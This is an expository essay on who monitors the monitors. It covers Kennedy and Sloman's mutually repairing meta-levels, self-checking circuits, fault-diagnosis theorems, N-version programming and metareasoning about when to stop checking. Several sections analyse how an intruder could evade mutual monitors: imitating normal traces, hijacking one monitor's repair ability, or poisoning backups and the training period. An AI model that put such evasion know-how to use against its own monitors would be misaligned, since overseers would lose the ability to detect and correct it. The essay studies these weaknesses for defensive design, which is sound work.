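A 3-Lisp program can shut down the interpreter that is checking it by calling QUIT once. An intruder who got code into a computer would want to shut down its monitors too, probably starting with whatever detects intruders. Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman, of the University of Birmingham, built an agent to survive such attacks. Its monitors form a loop in which each watches and repairs the others.

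### A single meta-management layer

The design starts from H-CogAff, Sloman's outline of a human-like mind. H-CogAff has three main layers that run at the same time. The reactive layer responds quickly to events with very little thought. The deliberative layer reasons about hypothetical situations and plans ahead. The meta-management layer evaluates the deliberative layer and interrupts it if, for example, it is making no progress.

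*Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) treats the first two layers together as the object level. Its example is a robot that plans to move a red block onto a blue one. The object level might predict that the red block will cover the top of the blue one, while the meta-level might predict that the robot will get confused because it knows little about blocks and surfaces.

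Singh added layers to cope with the faults of lower ones. Sloman (2008) also recommends layers in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, because they keep each part simple. A single controller for every situation a robot might meet would be very complicated, so it is often easier to write one module for each type of situation and another to switch between them. Switching can also be difficult, so a further controller might monitor it. Sloman writes that such a design could in principle have "arbitrarily many layers of meta-control, but in practice there will be limits". H-CogAff has one layer of meta-management and nothing above it.

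Mistakes in the meta-management layer can affect the rest of the system. H-CogAff also has alarm mechanisms, which run constantly and can make the whole system freeze or change direction in an emergency. They may rely on fast, crude pattern matching, which raises false alarms and misses some dangers, so meta-management controls how easily an alarm can interrupt other work. If it set the threshold for interruption too high, it would block true alarms as well as false ones, and no higher layer would detect the mistake.

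Kennedy objects that a central meta-level "cannot monitor its own operation independently". An attacker may change the meta-level's fault-detection code or stop part of it from running. Its model of the object level may also be wrong or incomplete, and it relies on that model just as the object level relies on its model of the world. Checking the meta-level's model would require another meta-level, whose own model could also be wrong or incomplete. To avoid this regress, Kennedy places the additional meta-levels side by side instead of stacking them.

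### A closed network

In Kennedy's simplest network, two meta-levels, M1 and M2, monitor the object level and each other. She calls such a network closed because every meta-level in it has a monitor. The idea comes partly from animal immune systems, though Sloman does not claim that anything in nature works this way.

The two meta-levels, M1 and M2, are each also an object level for the other. In Nelson and Narens's scheme, the meta-level monitors the object level but is not monitored by it. Kennedy instead treats "meta-level" and "object level" as roles that one component can play at the same time. M1 monitors M2 with the same rules it uses to monitor the object level.

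This reuse keeps the design small and makes each monitor's behaviour easier for the other to learn. However, a bug in the rule that compares traces would affect both monitors. Kennedy also recognises that if M2 used the same knowledge and methods as M1, it would have no grounds for questioning M1's conclusions. She suggests that M1 could track which rules the object level uses, while M2 compares snapshots of short-term memory to find out how beliefs and goals changed. The monitors would then be less likely to make the same mistake, but they could share less code.

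The monitors also have to run at the same time. If Kennedy's components took turns, as the object level and meta-level do in MIDCA, an object level that didn't hand over control would stop both monitors. Running concurrently also lets a monitor adapt. For example, M2 could start collecting a more detailed trace of M1 after detecting something odd. But Kennedy expects the monitors to coordinate repairs and usually make them one at a time, because simultaneous repairs could interfere with each other.

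### The Treasure world

Kennedy tested mutual monitoring in Treasure, a simple virtual world where a vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches, and has to recharge regularly. The collected treasure gradually loses value, and the system "dies" if that value falls below a minimum.

The vehicle's control program consists of rules, each with a condition and an action, such as "if there is a ditch ahead, turn". Separate sets of rules handle sensing, perception, reasoning, acting and monitoring. A rule "fires" when its condition holds and the program carries out its action. The trace lists the rules that have recently fired.

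The version Kennedy built was simpler than the network of M1 and M2 around one object level. It had several agents, each with a meta-level and an identical copy of the object level. A meta-level could inspect and change another agent's meta-level but had no direct access to that agent's object level. *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support* (Kennedy, 2022) still describes mutual metacognition as possible among several agents or within one.

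Each monitor models normal behaviour as patterns of rule firings for different activities. Suppose avoiding a ditch normally involves three rules, which detect the ditch, predict a fall and turn the vehicle. If an attacker deletes the first rule, the other two are not triggered, and the trace of rule firings near a ditch no longer matches the usual pattern.

Such a model is much smaller than a copy of the component it describes. In Treasure, M2's model of M1 contains only the patterns of rules that M1 fires when working properly. It does not need to include M1's model of M2, which would have to include M2's model of M1, and so on.

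### Learning what normal looks like

The monitors learn these patterns by observation, with a method that Kennedy and Sloman described in *Acquiring a Self-Model to Enable Autonomous Recovery from Faults and Intrusions* (2002). With two meta-levels, training and operation have three phases:

1. In a protected environment without attacks, both monitors learn how the object level normally behaves. The object level deals only with situations it has learned to handle.
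2. Attacks begin, but only on the object level. M1 detects and repairs the damage while M2 learns which rules M1 fires in the process. Then they swap places.
3. Attacks can now hit any part of the system, including the monitors. If M1 fails, M2 detects the failure with the model it built in the second phase, and repairs M1.

The second phase is necessary because a monitor does its most important work when something has gone wrong. If M2 had observed M1 only when nothing was wrong, it would have no pattern for a proper repair and might treat M1's first repair as a fault.

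Even so, M2 never observes M1 repairing M2, and could hardly do so reliably, since M2 would be broken at the time. Kennedy assumes that M1 fires roughly the same rules when it repairs M2 as when it repairs the object level, and argues that this is reasonable because the rules are reused. The training method therefore depends on the same reuse that exposes the monitors to shared bugs.

### Two signs of a fault

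A monitor in Treasure attributes a failure to a set of rules only if the trace differs from the expected pattern and the outside world has become unexpectedly worse for the vehicle. Kennedy and Sloman (2003), in *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, assign these checks to different components. Some compare traces with the model of normal activity, while others measure the quality of performance.

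Either sign alone could mislead a monitor, because an unfamiliar but harmless situation can produce an odd trace, and the world can worsen by chance while the vehicle is working properly. Requiring both signs makes false alarms rarer. If 5% of normal traces look abnormal and the world unexpectedly worsens in 2% of normal periods, both occur in only 0.1% of normal periods, assuming they are independent. But requiring both also makes the monitor miss more faults. If each sign appears in 90% of real faults, again independently, both appear in only 81%.

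Some faults would reliably produce only one sign. If the vehicle's usual rules led to a bad result, the world would get worse but the trace would look normal. The monitor would leave the vehicle alone, much as Minsky's B-brain misses a confident mistake. An intruder's code that only copied information would produce an odd trace but no loss of treasure.

The second sign is even less useful for faults in monitors, because a disabled fault detector does the vehicle no harm until something else breaks. If M2 waited for the world to get worse before repairing M1, it would leave M1 broken until another fault occurred.

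When a monitor attributes a fault to a component, it immediately replaces that component with a trusted backup copy. Kennedy calls this reactive repair. It is fast and simple because it requires no explanation of how the damage occurred. It suits attacks and accidental damage, where the original code was sound, but it cannot fix design errors, because the backup contains them too.

Replacement also doesn't help when the agent lacks knowledge. Kennedy describes a robot that tries to lift a tea cup and finds it stuck to the table. Its model predicts that cups are light and easy to lift, and this prediction fails even though every component works as designed. Restoring the components would leave the robot with the same wrong expectation. The robot needs to diagnose the failure as a gap in its knowledge and examine the cup or the table.

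### What the tests found

Kennedy tested the system by injecting faults. Some affected the agent's perception, so that it might miss a nearby ditch. Others affected the components that detect and recover from faults.

Kennedy and Sloman reported in 2003 that the system could recover from "certain kinds of hostile code attacks" that caused it to make wrong decisions, even if some of its self-monitoring components were also out of action. Kennedy's 2008 account also describes the replacement of faulty components as successful. The result shows that monitors can repair each other in one small world, which a diagram of a closed network could not show. But the 2008 account doesn't give the number of injected faults, the recovery rate or the false-alarm rate, so it leaves open how often the monitors succeed. It also doesn't compare the system with a single meta-level that has the same backups,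 so it leaves open how much the second monitor contributes.

Kennedy also built a working network of three meta-levels, each monitoring the other two. She describes the environment as restricted and artificial and considers large real-world systems a significant challenge.

### When monitors disagree

Two monitors can contradict each other. Suppose M1 reports that the object level made an error at step S, while M2 reports that step S was fine, that the error is at step U, and that M1 is therefore faulty too. M1 may also report a fault in M2. The reports then do not identify which component is broken. Computer engineers have a theorem on how many units a system needs to identify the faulty ones.

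Kennedy compares this with a person who thinks, "I suspect I made a mistake at step S, but I may be wrong about that." In her analysis, "I" refers to different components. M1 has the suspicion, the object level made the supposed mistake, and M2 has the doubt. People live with such doubts, though they may become indecisive, and she expects her agent could too.

Disagreement becomes more serious when the monitors act on it. M1 might restore M2 from a backup, and the restored M2 might then detect unusual activity in M1 and restore M1, which would start the cycle again. Minsky warned of this kind of instability.

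Kennedy's first remedy is a rule of precedence. The first monitor to choose an action broadcasts its choice, which blocks the others from acting. They can evaluate the action only once it has made some progress, and this delay should prevent rapid oscillation. A monitor can also interrupt another that is holding a resource without making progress, so the system should not lock up. Slower oscillation can still occur, which Kennedy accepts for complex problems because people also make false starts.

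The rule works only if the monitors follow it. A monitor containing hostile code could keep broadcasting new actions and block the others. Kennedy acknowledges that oscillation is harder to avoid in this case, because a hostile monitor can do rapid damage instead of just failing to fix a problem. She turns to majority voting, a standard method in fault-tolerant computing. With three monitors, two sound ones can stop a third from acting. But two hostile monitors can outvote a sound one, and three monitors with the same bug can agree on the wrong repair.

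Voting also makes training harder, because each monitor has to learn how the others normally vote as well as what else they normally do. The training phase has to activate the whole voting procedure so that its patterns appear in the traces. Any mechanism that coordinates the monitors becomes part of the behaviour they have to check. A network can check it without adding another level, but every monitor then has more to learn. Kennedy writes that in a large system the monitors would have to learn in parallel, instead of one after another as in her tests.

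### The cost of watching everything

The number of connections grows quickly too. If *m* meta-levels all monitor each other and *n* object levels, the number of monitoring connections is

*m*(*m* − 1) + *mn*.

A system with one object level needs 4 connections if it has two meta-levels and 9 if it has three. With ten meta-levels and ten object levels, it needs 190. The monitors also use computing time, and their mistaken interventions can disrupt the object level's task.

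Kennedy proposes that the monitors start with many connections and disable one when enough monitors agree that it has been unproductive or harmful. This would save time, but a connection that has never revealed a fault may lead to a component that has not failed yet. If that component has no other connection to a monitor, disabling this one would leave it unmonitored. Kennedy grants that "some gaps in coverage will exist" in practice, and requires only that every component essential for the agent's survival be protected. The designer then has to identify the essential components correctly, which can be hard, as GitLab's email settings showed.

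### What an intruder would have to do

Sloman claims that when monitors watch each other, each can detect damage to any of the others and restore the original code, so an intruder "must simultaneously disable all the monitors to avoid detection". He adds that a trained monitor can also detect anomalies in its own behaviour. By Kennedy's argument, this self-check is not independent, because a fault may disable it along with the rest of the monitor.

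If the monitors fail independently, they give strong protection. Suppose each of three monitors has a 1% chance of being out of action in a given hour. The chance that all three are out in the same hour is then one in a million. But if there is also a one in a thousand chance of an attack that exploits a rule they all share, the chance that they all fail rises to about one in a thousand, and a fourth monitor with the same rule would hardly change it.

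Sloman's claim applies to an intruder that switches monitors off, because the remaining monitors can detect that the expected activity has stopped. An intruder would have an easier task if it left every monitor running and either imitated the normal pattern of rule firings or avoided making the world worse for the vehicle.

An intruder could also take over a single monitor, M1, and use its ability to change M2's code to install altered code disguised as a repair. The intruder would not have to attack both monitors at once, but M1 would have to act before M2 repaired it. In SALS, a corrupted lower layer has no comparable way to rewrite the layer above it. Requiring a majority vote before any repair would reduce this danger of mutual repair, provided that the hostile monitor could not ignore the vote.

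### What nothing in the network checks

The monitors cannot check that their first training period was safe, and they learn to treat whatever they observe in it as normal. If an intruder's rules were already running during that period, the monitors would learn them as normal too, and would later treat their absence as an anomaly. In Treasure, Kennedy could keep attacks out because she controlled the simulation. In a working computer, someone outside the system would have to make sure that it was free of intruders when training began.

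The network also doesn't control the backup copies. If an intruder changed the backup of M1 and then damaged M1, M2 would correctly detect the damage and install the intruder's code from the backup. Another monitor could compare the backups with a stored description of what they should contain, but then the system would rely on that description instead.

All the components, including the rules of the vehicle and the monitors, also run in SimAgent, a toolkit for building agents that Sloman developed with Riccardo Poli. The monitors have to treat the traces as accurate, however well protected the recorder is. If the toolkit left certain rule firings out of every trace from the start, the monitors would learn the incomplete patterns as normal. Kennedy noted in 2022 that SimAgent is no longer supported, so anyone reviving the experiment would have to find such faults without help from SimAgent's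 developers.

Kennedy wants each monitor to run without depending on the others. Sloman points out that even a computer with one processor can support concurrent processes, because each keeps its state in memory while they share the processor. But in Treasure, SimAgent manages this sharing, so every monitor depends on it. A single fault that froze SimAgent would disable all the monitors at once.

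## Self-checking circuits and computers that test each other

Kennedy and Sloman showed that monitors can repair each other, but they could not prove that their network would catch every fault because they had no complete list of the faults a monitor could have. Circuit engineers often have such a list. For example, a wire can stick at 0 or at 1, and a circuit has a finite number of wires. With a complete list of faults, the question of who checks the checker has exact answers, and engineers had found two of the main ones by the end of the 1960s.

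### A checker with two output wires

Many computers protect data with a parity digit, an extra binary digit that makes the number of 1s in each message odd. If one digit flips, the number of 1s becomes even, which a checking circuit can detect. *Self-Checking Error Checker for Parity Coded Data* (Carter and Schneider, 1971) describes a parity checker that tests itself while it does its normal work. IBM filed a patent application for this checker in 1968.

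An ordinary checker has one output wire, which might carry 1 for "fine" and 0 for "error". If that wire sticks at 1, correct data will never reveal the fault, because 1 is the right answer for correct data. The checker then passes every later error. GitLab's failure emails had the same weakness, because a broken alert and a good backup both produced no email.

Carter and Schneider conclude that a self-testing checker needs at least two output wires. In their design, 01 and 10 mean "fine", while 00 and 11 mean "error". Each wire carries 0 for some correct messages and 1 for others, so a wire stuck at one value eventually matches the other and produces an error signal.

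The checker for a 9-digit message divides the digits into a group of five and a group of four. Each group has a circuit that outputs 1 if the group contains an odd number of 1s. A correct message contains an odd number of 1s, so exactly one group does too, and the two outputs differ. A single flipped digit makes them equal. Four well-chosen correct messages are enough to test every part of both circuits.

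### One normal input and one internal fault

The same two-wire output works for a comparator that checks whether two copies of a circuit agree. Tamir and Sequin (1984), in *Design and Application of Self-Testing Comparators Implemented with MOS PLA's*, call the comparator the critical element of such a system, because a broken one can hide disagreements between the copies. Their comparator builds on an earlier one by Carter and Schneider, known as a two-rail checker. It receives the first copy's digits unchanged and the second copy's digits with 0s and 1s swapped.

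Suppose each copy produces two digits. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the first copy's digits, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the flipped digits of the second. The output wires *x* and *y* are then:

*x* = (*a*₁ and *a*₂) or (*r*₁ and *r*₂)

*y* = (*a*₁ and *r*₂) or (*a*₂ and *r*₁)

If both copies produce 10, then *a*₁ = 1, *a*₂ = 0, *r*₁ = 0 and *r*₂ = 1. Neither half of *x* holds, so *x* = 0, but the first half of *y* holds, so *y* = 1. The output is 01, which means "fine".

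Now suppose the gate for "*a*₁ and *r*₂" sticks at 0. The same input gives *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, which means "error". The data were correct, so the error signal reveals a fault in the checker itself.

| First copy | Second copy | Healthy checker | Checker with the stuck gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 10, fine | 10, fine |
| 01 | 01 | 01, fine | 01, fine |
| 10 | 10 | 01, fine | 00, error |
| 11 | 11 | 10, fine | 10, fine |
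| 10 | 00 | 11, error | 10, fine |

In the last row, the copies disagree and the broken checker misses it. The design is therefore safe only if both copies happen to produce 10, which exposes the stuck gate, before they disagree in a way the gate would hide.

### What the guarantee assumes

Engineers call a checker of this kind totally self-checking, always with respect to a stated list of faults. Omaña, Rossi and Metra, in *High Speed and Highly Testable Parallel Two-Rail Code Checker*, give the two usual timing assumptions, which are that faults occur one at a time and that enough time passes between them for the checker to receive every valid input.

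The second assumption can be hard to meet. Tamir and Sequin prove that a comparator built as a single two-level block needs a separate internal line for every valid input, and only that input can reveal that its line has stuck at 0. For 32-bit numbers, there are about 4.3 billion valid inputs. Designers therefore usually build a large checker as a tree of checkers for two-bit numbers, each of which needs to receive only its own four valid inputs. The checker that Omaña and colleagues designed needs only two input words to reveal the faults it can detect in operation.

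The list of faults is also hard to draw up. By 1984 the traditional list, which assumed a single wire stuck at 0 or 1, no longer fitted the chips engineers were making. A single defect could disturb several wires, or leave one at a voltage that some gates read as 0 and others as 1. Tamir and Sequin listed twelve types of fault for their comparator and found several that no valid input would reveal. They dealt with these through the physical layout, for example by never putting two lines that feed the same output next to each other.

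Omaña and colleagues found a similar gap in their own checker. If certain transistors fail to switch on, the fault has no visible effect on valid inputs, but the checker may lose the ability to detect invalid ones. They suggest testing the checker with deliberately invalid words while it is out of service.

A two-wire error signal also does not show whether the fault is in the data or in the checker. *Totally self-checking checkers with separate internal fault indication* (Gaitanis, 1988) presents a design for checkers with an extra signal that only internal faults can trigger. Although a few internal faults still appear on the signal for bad data, this design comes much closer to adequacy than any of the reasoning programs did.

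The checker monitors itself, so in the regress argument it is a loop of length one. But another circuit has to read its two wires. Carter and Schneider require that circuit to tolerate a single failure of its own, and suggest either another self-checking checker or three copies with a vote. However many checkers the designer combines, the last pair of wires leads out of the self-checking part, to a repair routine or a technician.

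### Two units cannot settle it, but three can

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied larger components, such as processors, that test each other. Each test ends in a verdict of "fine" or "faulty". The verdict is always right if the tester is healthy, but it may be right or wrong if the tester is faulty.

Suppose two units, A and B, test each other and at most one is faulty. If A is faulty, B reports this, but A may also report B as faulty. The same two reports can appear if B is faulty. So when each unit reports the other, the reports don't show which one is faulty, and repeating the tests doesn't help if the faulty unit gives the same report again. Kennedy's two meta-levels have this problem when they contradict each other.

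A third unit resolves the matter. Let A test B, B test C, and C test A, again with at most one fault.

| Faulty unit | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| A | Anything | Fine | Faulty |
| B | Faulty | Anything | Fine |
| C | Fine | Faulty | Anything |

Every pair of rows differs in at least one column where neither entry is "anything", so no set of verdicts fits more than one row. Three tests are therefore enough to identify the faulty unit.

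This is Hurwicz's circle of three guards, which can expose one corrupt guard if the honest ones notice everything. But Preparata and colleagues note that in a ring of any size, if every verdict is "fine", then either no unit is faulty or all of them are.

### The general condition

To identify up to *t* faulty units from a single round of tests, a system must meet two conditions:

1. It has at least 2*t* + 1 units.
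2. Each unit has at least *t* others that test it.

The proof of the first condition extends the case of A and B. Suppose 2*t* units are split into two equal halves, and each half reports its own members as fine and the other half as faulty. The reports would be the same whichever half was faulty.

For the second, suppose a unit has fewer than *t* testers. All of them could be faulty, which would make their verdicts worthless. The unit itself could then be healthy or faulty without taking the total number of faulty units above *t*.

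Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that the two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other. With mutual tests they may not be, as an example with five units and up to two faults shows:

- A tests B and C.
- B tests A and C.
- C tests D and E.
- D tests E and A.
- E tests D and B.

Each unit has two testers, as the second condition requires. But if C is faulty and D and E report each other as faulty, the only other verdicts on D and E come from C, so the system again has two units contradicting each other. More tests would solve this, since Preparata and colleagues show that 2*t* + 1 units always suffice if every unit tests every other.

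A system doesn't need that much mutual testing. Five units that all test each other perform 20 tests, whereas a good arrangement can identify two faults with 10. The saving grows if engineers can repair one unit at a time and then test again, because each round has to identify only one faulty unit. With 14 units and up to 6 faults, this takes 24 tests per round instead of at least 84.

The theorem therefore gives a designer the number of monitors and the connections they need, which Kennedy had to leave to trial and judgement. It assumes that the number of faults is limited and that healthy testers never make mistakes. Something also has to collect the verdicts and work out the diagnosis, and the model does not allow for its failure.

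### The arithmetic of independent misses

A designer whose monitors do make mistakes might hope to compensate by adding more of them. If each monitor misses a share *m* of all faults, and the misses are independent, then the share that *k* monitors all miss is

*m*ᵏ.

With *m* = 10%, two monitors miss 1% of faults, three miss 0.1%, and six miss one in a million. Adding monitors also causes more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of good cases and any of them can stop the work, three monitors stop about 14% of good cases.

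The formula fails if the monitors share a blind spot, as Kennedy's would if they all used the same faulty rule. If 1% of faults are of a type that every monitor misses, six monitors together still miss about 1%.

Engineers have good reason to assume that copies of a hardware part wear out independently, because two copies rarely break at the same moment. Eckhardt and colleagues caution in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that this does not immediately follow for software. Software faults are design mistakes rather than wear, so every copy of a program contains them.

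N-version programming is an attempt to restore independence. Several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. Two versions will rarely fail together if their authors make different mistakes, but nobody had rigorously tested that assumption before the mid-1980s.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports a test of this assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to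 discuss the project with each other.

Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Every student got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their output with that of another program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of a case's 241 results differed.

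The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed in 9,656 of the million test cases. If they had failed independently, at least two would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. The statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level by a wide margin.

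As far as anyone could tell, the students had not copied from each other. An early analysis found that every common fault involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one program tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but missed the case of 180 degrees. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the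 common ones.

Versions can also fail together without having the same fault. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some faults in these programs were in unrelated parts of the code but caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were difficult in several ways. Two monitors with different bugs may therefore still miss the same cases.

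### The dispute

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the result, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the programs were small classroom exercises, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own six-version study, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

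Knight and Leveson replied that a vote depends on whether programs fail together, not on whether their faults are identical, and that the six-version study had not measured coincident failures. Its 64-page specification had also fixed the algorithms in detail, which left little room for the versions to differ. They added that a later NASA study of 20 programs had measured coincident failures and reached the same conclusion as theirs, even though it used a method close to the one the critics recommended. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in the NASA study.

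Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, since their critics offered no measurements that contradicted them. The objection that the programs were small and written by students is fair, but it also applies to the critics' experiments. Knight and Leveson had themselves limited their conclusion to one application.

The extra versions still reduced failures substantially. A single version failed in about 700 of the million cases on average, and a group of three failed in about 40. The formula overstated the improvement because it assumed independent failures, which would have brought the figure down to about one.

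### What carries over to monitors of reasoning

The negative results apply almost unchanged to monitors of reasoning. For example, the minimum of 2*t* + 1 still holds if a faulty monitor can give any verdict, because the theorem already generously assumes that sound monitors are always right. Letting sound monitors make mistakes only adds ambiguity.

The guarantees are harder to transfer because they depend on a list of faults. Kopetz (2004), an engineer of fault-tolerant computers, asks designers to write down a "fault hypothesis" that covers which parts can fail, how, and how often. He recommends a separate "never give up" strategy for rare events beyond the faults that the system must tolerate without disruption. Nobody can write a complete fault hypothesis for reasoning, since a belief or a plan can be wrong in endlessly many ways. Cox and Ram's library of failure patterns for Meta-AQUA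 is an attempt at one, but it covers only the failures they thought of.

Self-testing has a similar problem. A two-rail checker works because ordinary data exercise all its parts. A monitor that looks for rare reasoning errors mostly processes sound reasoning, so the part that should recognise an error may hardly ever run. A designer can test that part by planting errors, as Omaña and colleagues do with wrong words, but can plant only errors of known types.

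Shared design faults also undermine the limit on the number of faulty units. If ten monitors are copies of one program, a bug in that program makes all ten faulty, so *t* is ten. Identifying them would take at least 21 units, 11 of them free of the bug and therefore not copies of that program.

Writing several different versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this again now that language models write code cheaply, although different language models can make correlated errors too. Anyone who builds several monitors this way can repeat Knight and Leveson's measurement by counting the faults that the monitors miss together and comparing the count with *m*ᵏ.

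The measurement becomes impractical when the target failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. For critical systems in airliners, the usual limit is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of operation. Similarly, if three monitors each miss 1% of faults, a tester would need several million known faults to confirm that together they miss only one in a million.

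## Programs that decide whether a further check is worth its cost

Every check takes time or money, so a designer can stop adding monitors when another would take more than it is likely to save. This rule seems to end the regress without requiring proof that the top monitor is trustworthy, but the regress comes back in a new form because applying the rule also takes time. A program that reasons about how long to reason must also decide how long to spend on that question.

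### The value of a computation

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treat each step of a program's reasoning as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the loss from delaying it. The program keeps taking the most valuable step and acts once no remaining step has a positive value.

Suppose a game-playing program rates move A at 10 points and move B at 8. Examining B further would change its rating to either 4 or 12, with equal chances. If the new rating is 4, the program plays A, as it would have done anyway. If it is 12, the program switches to B and gains 2 points. The expected gain is 1 point, so if the delay loses 0.4 points, the net gain is 0.6. If the examination could only move B's rating to 7 or 9, it would gain nothing, because the program would play A in both cases.

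Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the general formula. If *α* is the rating of the best move so far and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the other move's new rating, the expected gain before subtracting the cost of time is

∫ (*x* − *α*) *p*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* above *α*.

By the same measure, a monitor's check has value only if its result could change what happens next. GitLab's failure emails had no value because nobody received them.

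### One meta-level with a simplified estimate

The exact value of a step depends on the steps that might follow it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out the full definition, which assumes that the program continues in the best possible way after the step and weighs the benefit against the computation used by the whole sequence. To calculate this value, the program would have to plan all its future reasoning, which can be harder than choosing a move. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved that three basic versions of this planning problem, including dividing time among several problems, are computationally hard.

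A second meta-level could decide how much effort to put into the estimate, but it would need an estimate of its own. Russell and Wefald keep a single meta-level and limit how much computation it needs. Under their single-step assumption, the program values each step as if it were the last one before it acts. In terms of the regress argument, they give up coverage, because nothing monitors the component that makes the estimates.

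Russell and Wefald show that the assumption is false in general. Suppose one more step could raise B's rating to at most 9.5, but a second step could raise it to 14. The first step has no value on its own, so the program plays A without taking either step.

*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that whenever the simplified rule continues, the best possible rule would also continue, so the simplified rule can stop too early but never too late. This saves time, but a monitor that follows the simplified rule may skip a check that was worth making. The paper also proves that the best rule stops with probability one, because an infinite expected number of steps would have an infinite expected cost.

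### Results in Othello

Russell and Wefald tested their method on the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. Both programs used the same formula to rate positions, but Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer of them.

Russell's refined version, MGSS2, examines the possible replies to a move one at a time instead of all at once. He reports preliminary results against alpha-beta search at two depths.

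| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, MGSS2 examined about one position for every 61 that alpha-beta did. The evidence that it played better is weak, since a player would win at least six of eight games against an equally good opponent about one time in seven. But matching alpha-beta with so little search is impressive.

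The table counts positions rather than time, so it leaves out the work of estimating what each step is worth, and that work starts the regress. Russell says the full formula is not easy to evaluate during a game, so MGSS2 uses an approximation and tables prepared beforehand, along with statistics about Othello positions. Russell adjusted the cost of time for each search depth until MGSS2 played at least as well as its opponent, so a person outside the program had a large part in determining when it stopped.

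### When to stop and when to look

An anytime algorithm is a program that gives an answer whenever someone stops it, and a better answer the longer it runs. A route planner might find a usable delivery route within a second and then keep shortening it. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) works out when to stop such a program. The solution is a policy, which is a table that lists a decision for each combination of time and answer quality.

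To calculate the policy, a designer needs two things:

- A performance profile, which gives the chance of reaching each quality level after a further period of running, given the current quality. It comes from statistics on the algorithm's past performance.
- A utility function, which gives the worth of an answer of a certain quality at a certain time.

The calculation works backwards from the program's latest possible stopping time, finding the best decision at each earlier moment. Unlike a single-step estimate, it can handle an algorithm that makes no progress for a while and then improves a lot. The designer does this computation-heavy reasoning about reasoning before the program runs, so the running program only looks up its next decision and doesn't need a second meta-level.

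Measuring the quality of the current answer can also take a lot of computation. Hansen and Cohen (1993) had described how to include monitoring costs in plans for agents that watch an uncertain environment. Hansen and Zilberstein assign a fixed cost, *C*, to each check of the algorithm's progress. Their cost-sensitive policy specifies how much longer to run the algorithm, and whether to check again at the end of that period or stop without checking.

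### A worked example

Suppose a courier's program starts with a rough route worth $10 and searches for a good one worth $20. It can run for up to three minutes, at $2 a minute. Each minute, it has a 50% chance of turning a rough route into a good one, and a good route stays good. If the program never checks its progress, the results are as follows.

| Minutes run | Chance of a good route | Expected worth of the route | Worth minus cost of time |
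|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | 50% | $15.00 | $13.00 |
| 2 | 75% | $17.50 | $13.50 |
| 3 | 87.5% | $18.75 | $12.75 |

The best plan without looking is to run for two minutes, for an expected $13.50. Looking could improve on this by letting the program stop as soon as it has a good route. Working backwards gives the value of each look:

1. If the route is still rough after two minutes, stopping gives $10 − $4 = $6. Running for the third minute gives an expected $15 − $6 = $9, so the program should continue.
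2. If the route is rough after one minute, running for two more minutes without looking gives $17.50 − $6 = $11.50. Running for one more minute and then looking gives an equal chance of $16, from a good route, or $9, from step 1. The average is $12.50, minus *C*. A second look is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than $1.
3. At the start, the program can run for one minute and look. It then has an equal chance of $18, from a good route, or the best result from step 2. If *C* is $1 or more, that result is $11.50, and the average is $14.75, minus *C*. This beats $13.50 only if *C* is less than $1.25.

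| Cost of a look | Best policy | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $1 | Look after one minute and, if the route is rough, again after two | $15.25 − 1.5*C* |
| $1 to $1.25 | Look after one minute and, if the route is rough, run for two more minutes without looking | $14.75 − *C* |
| More than $1.25 | Run for two minutes and never look | $13.50 |

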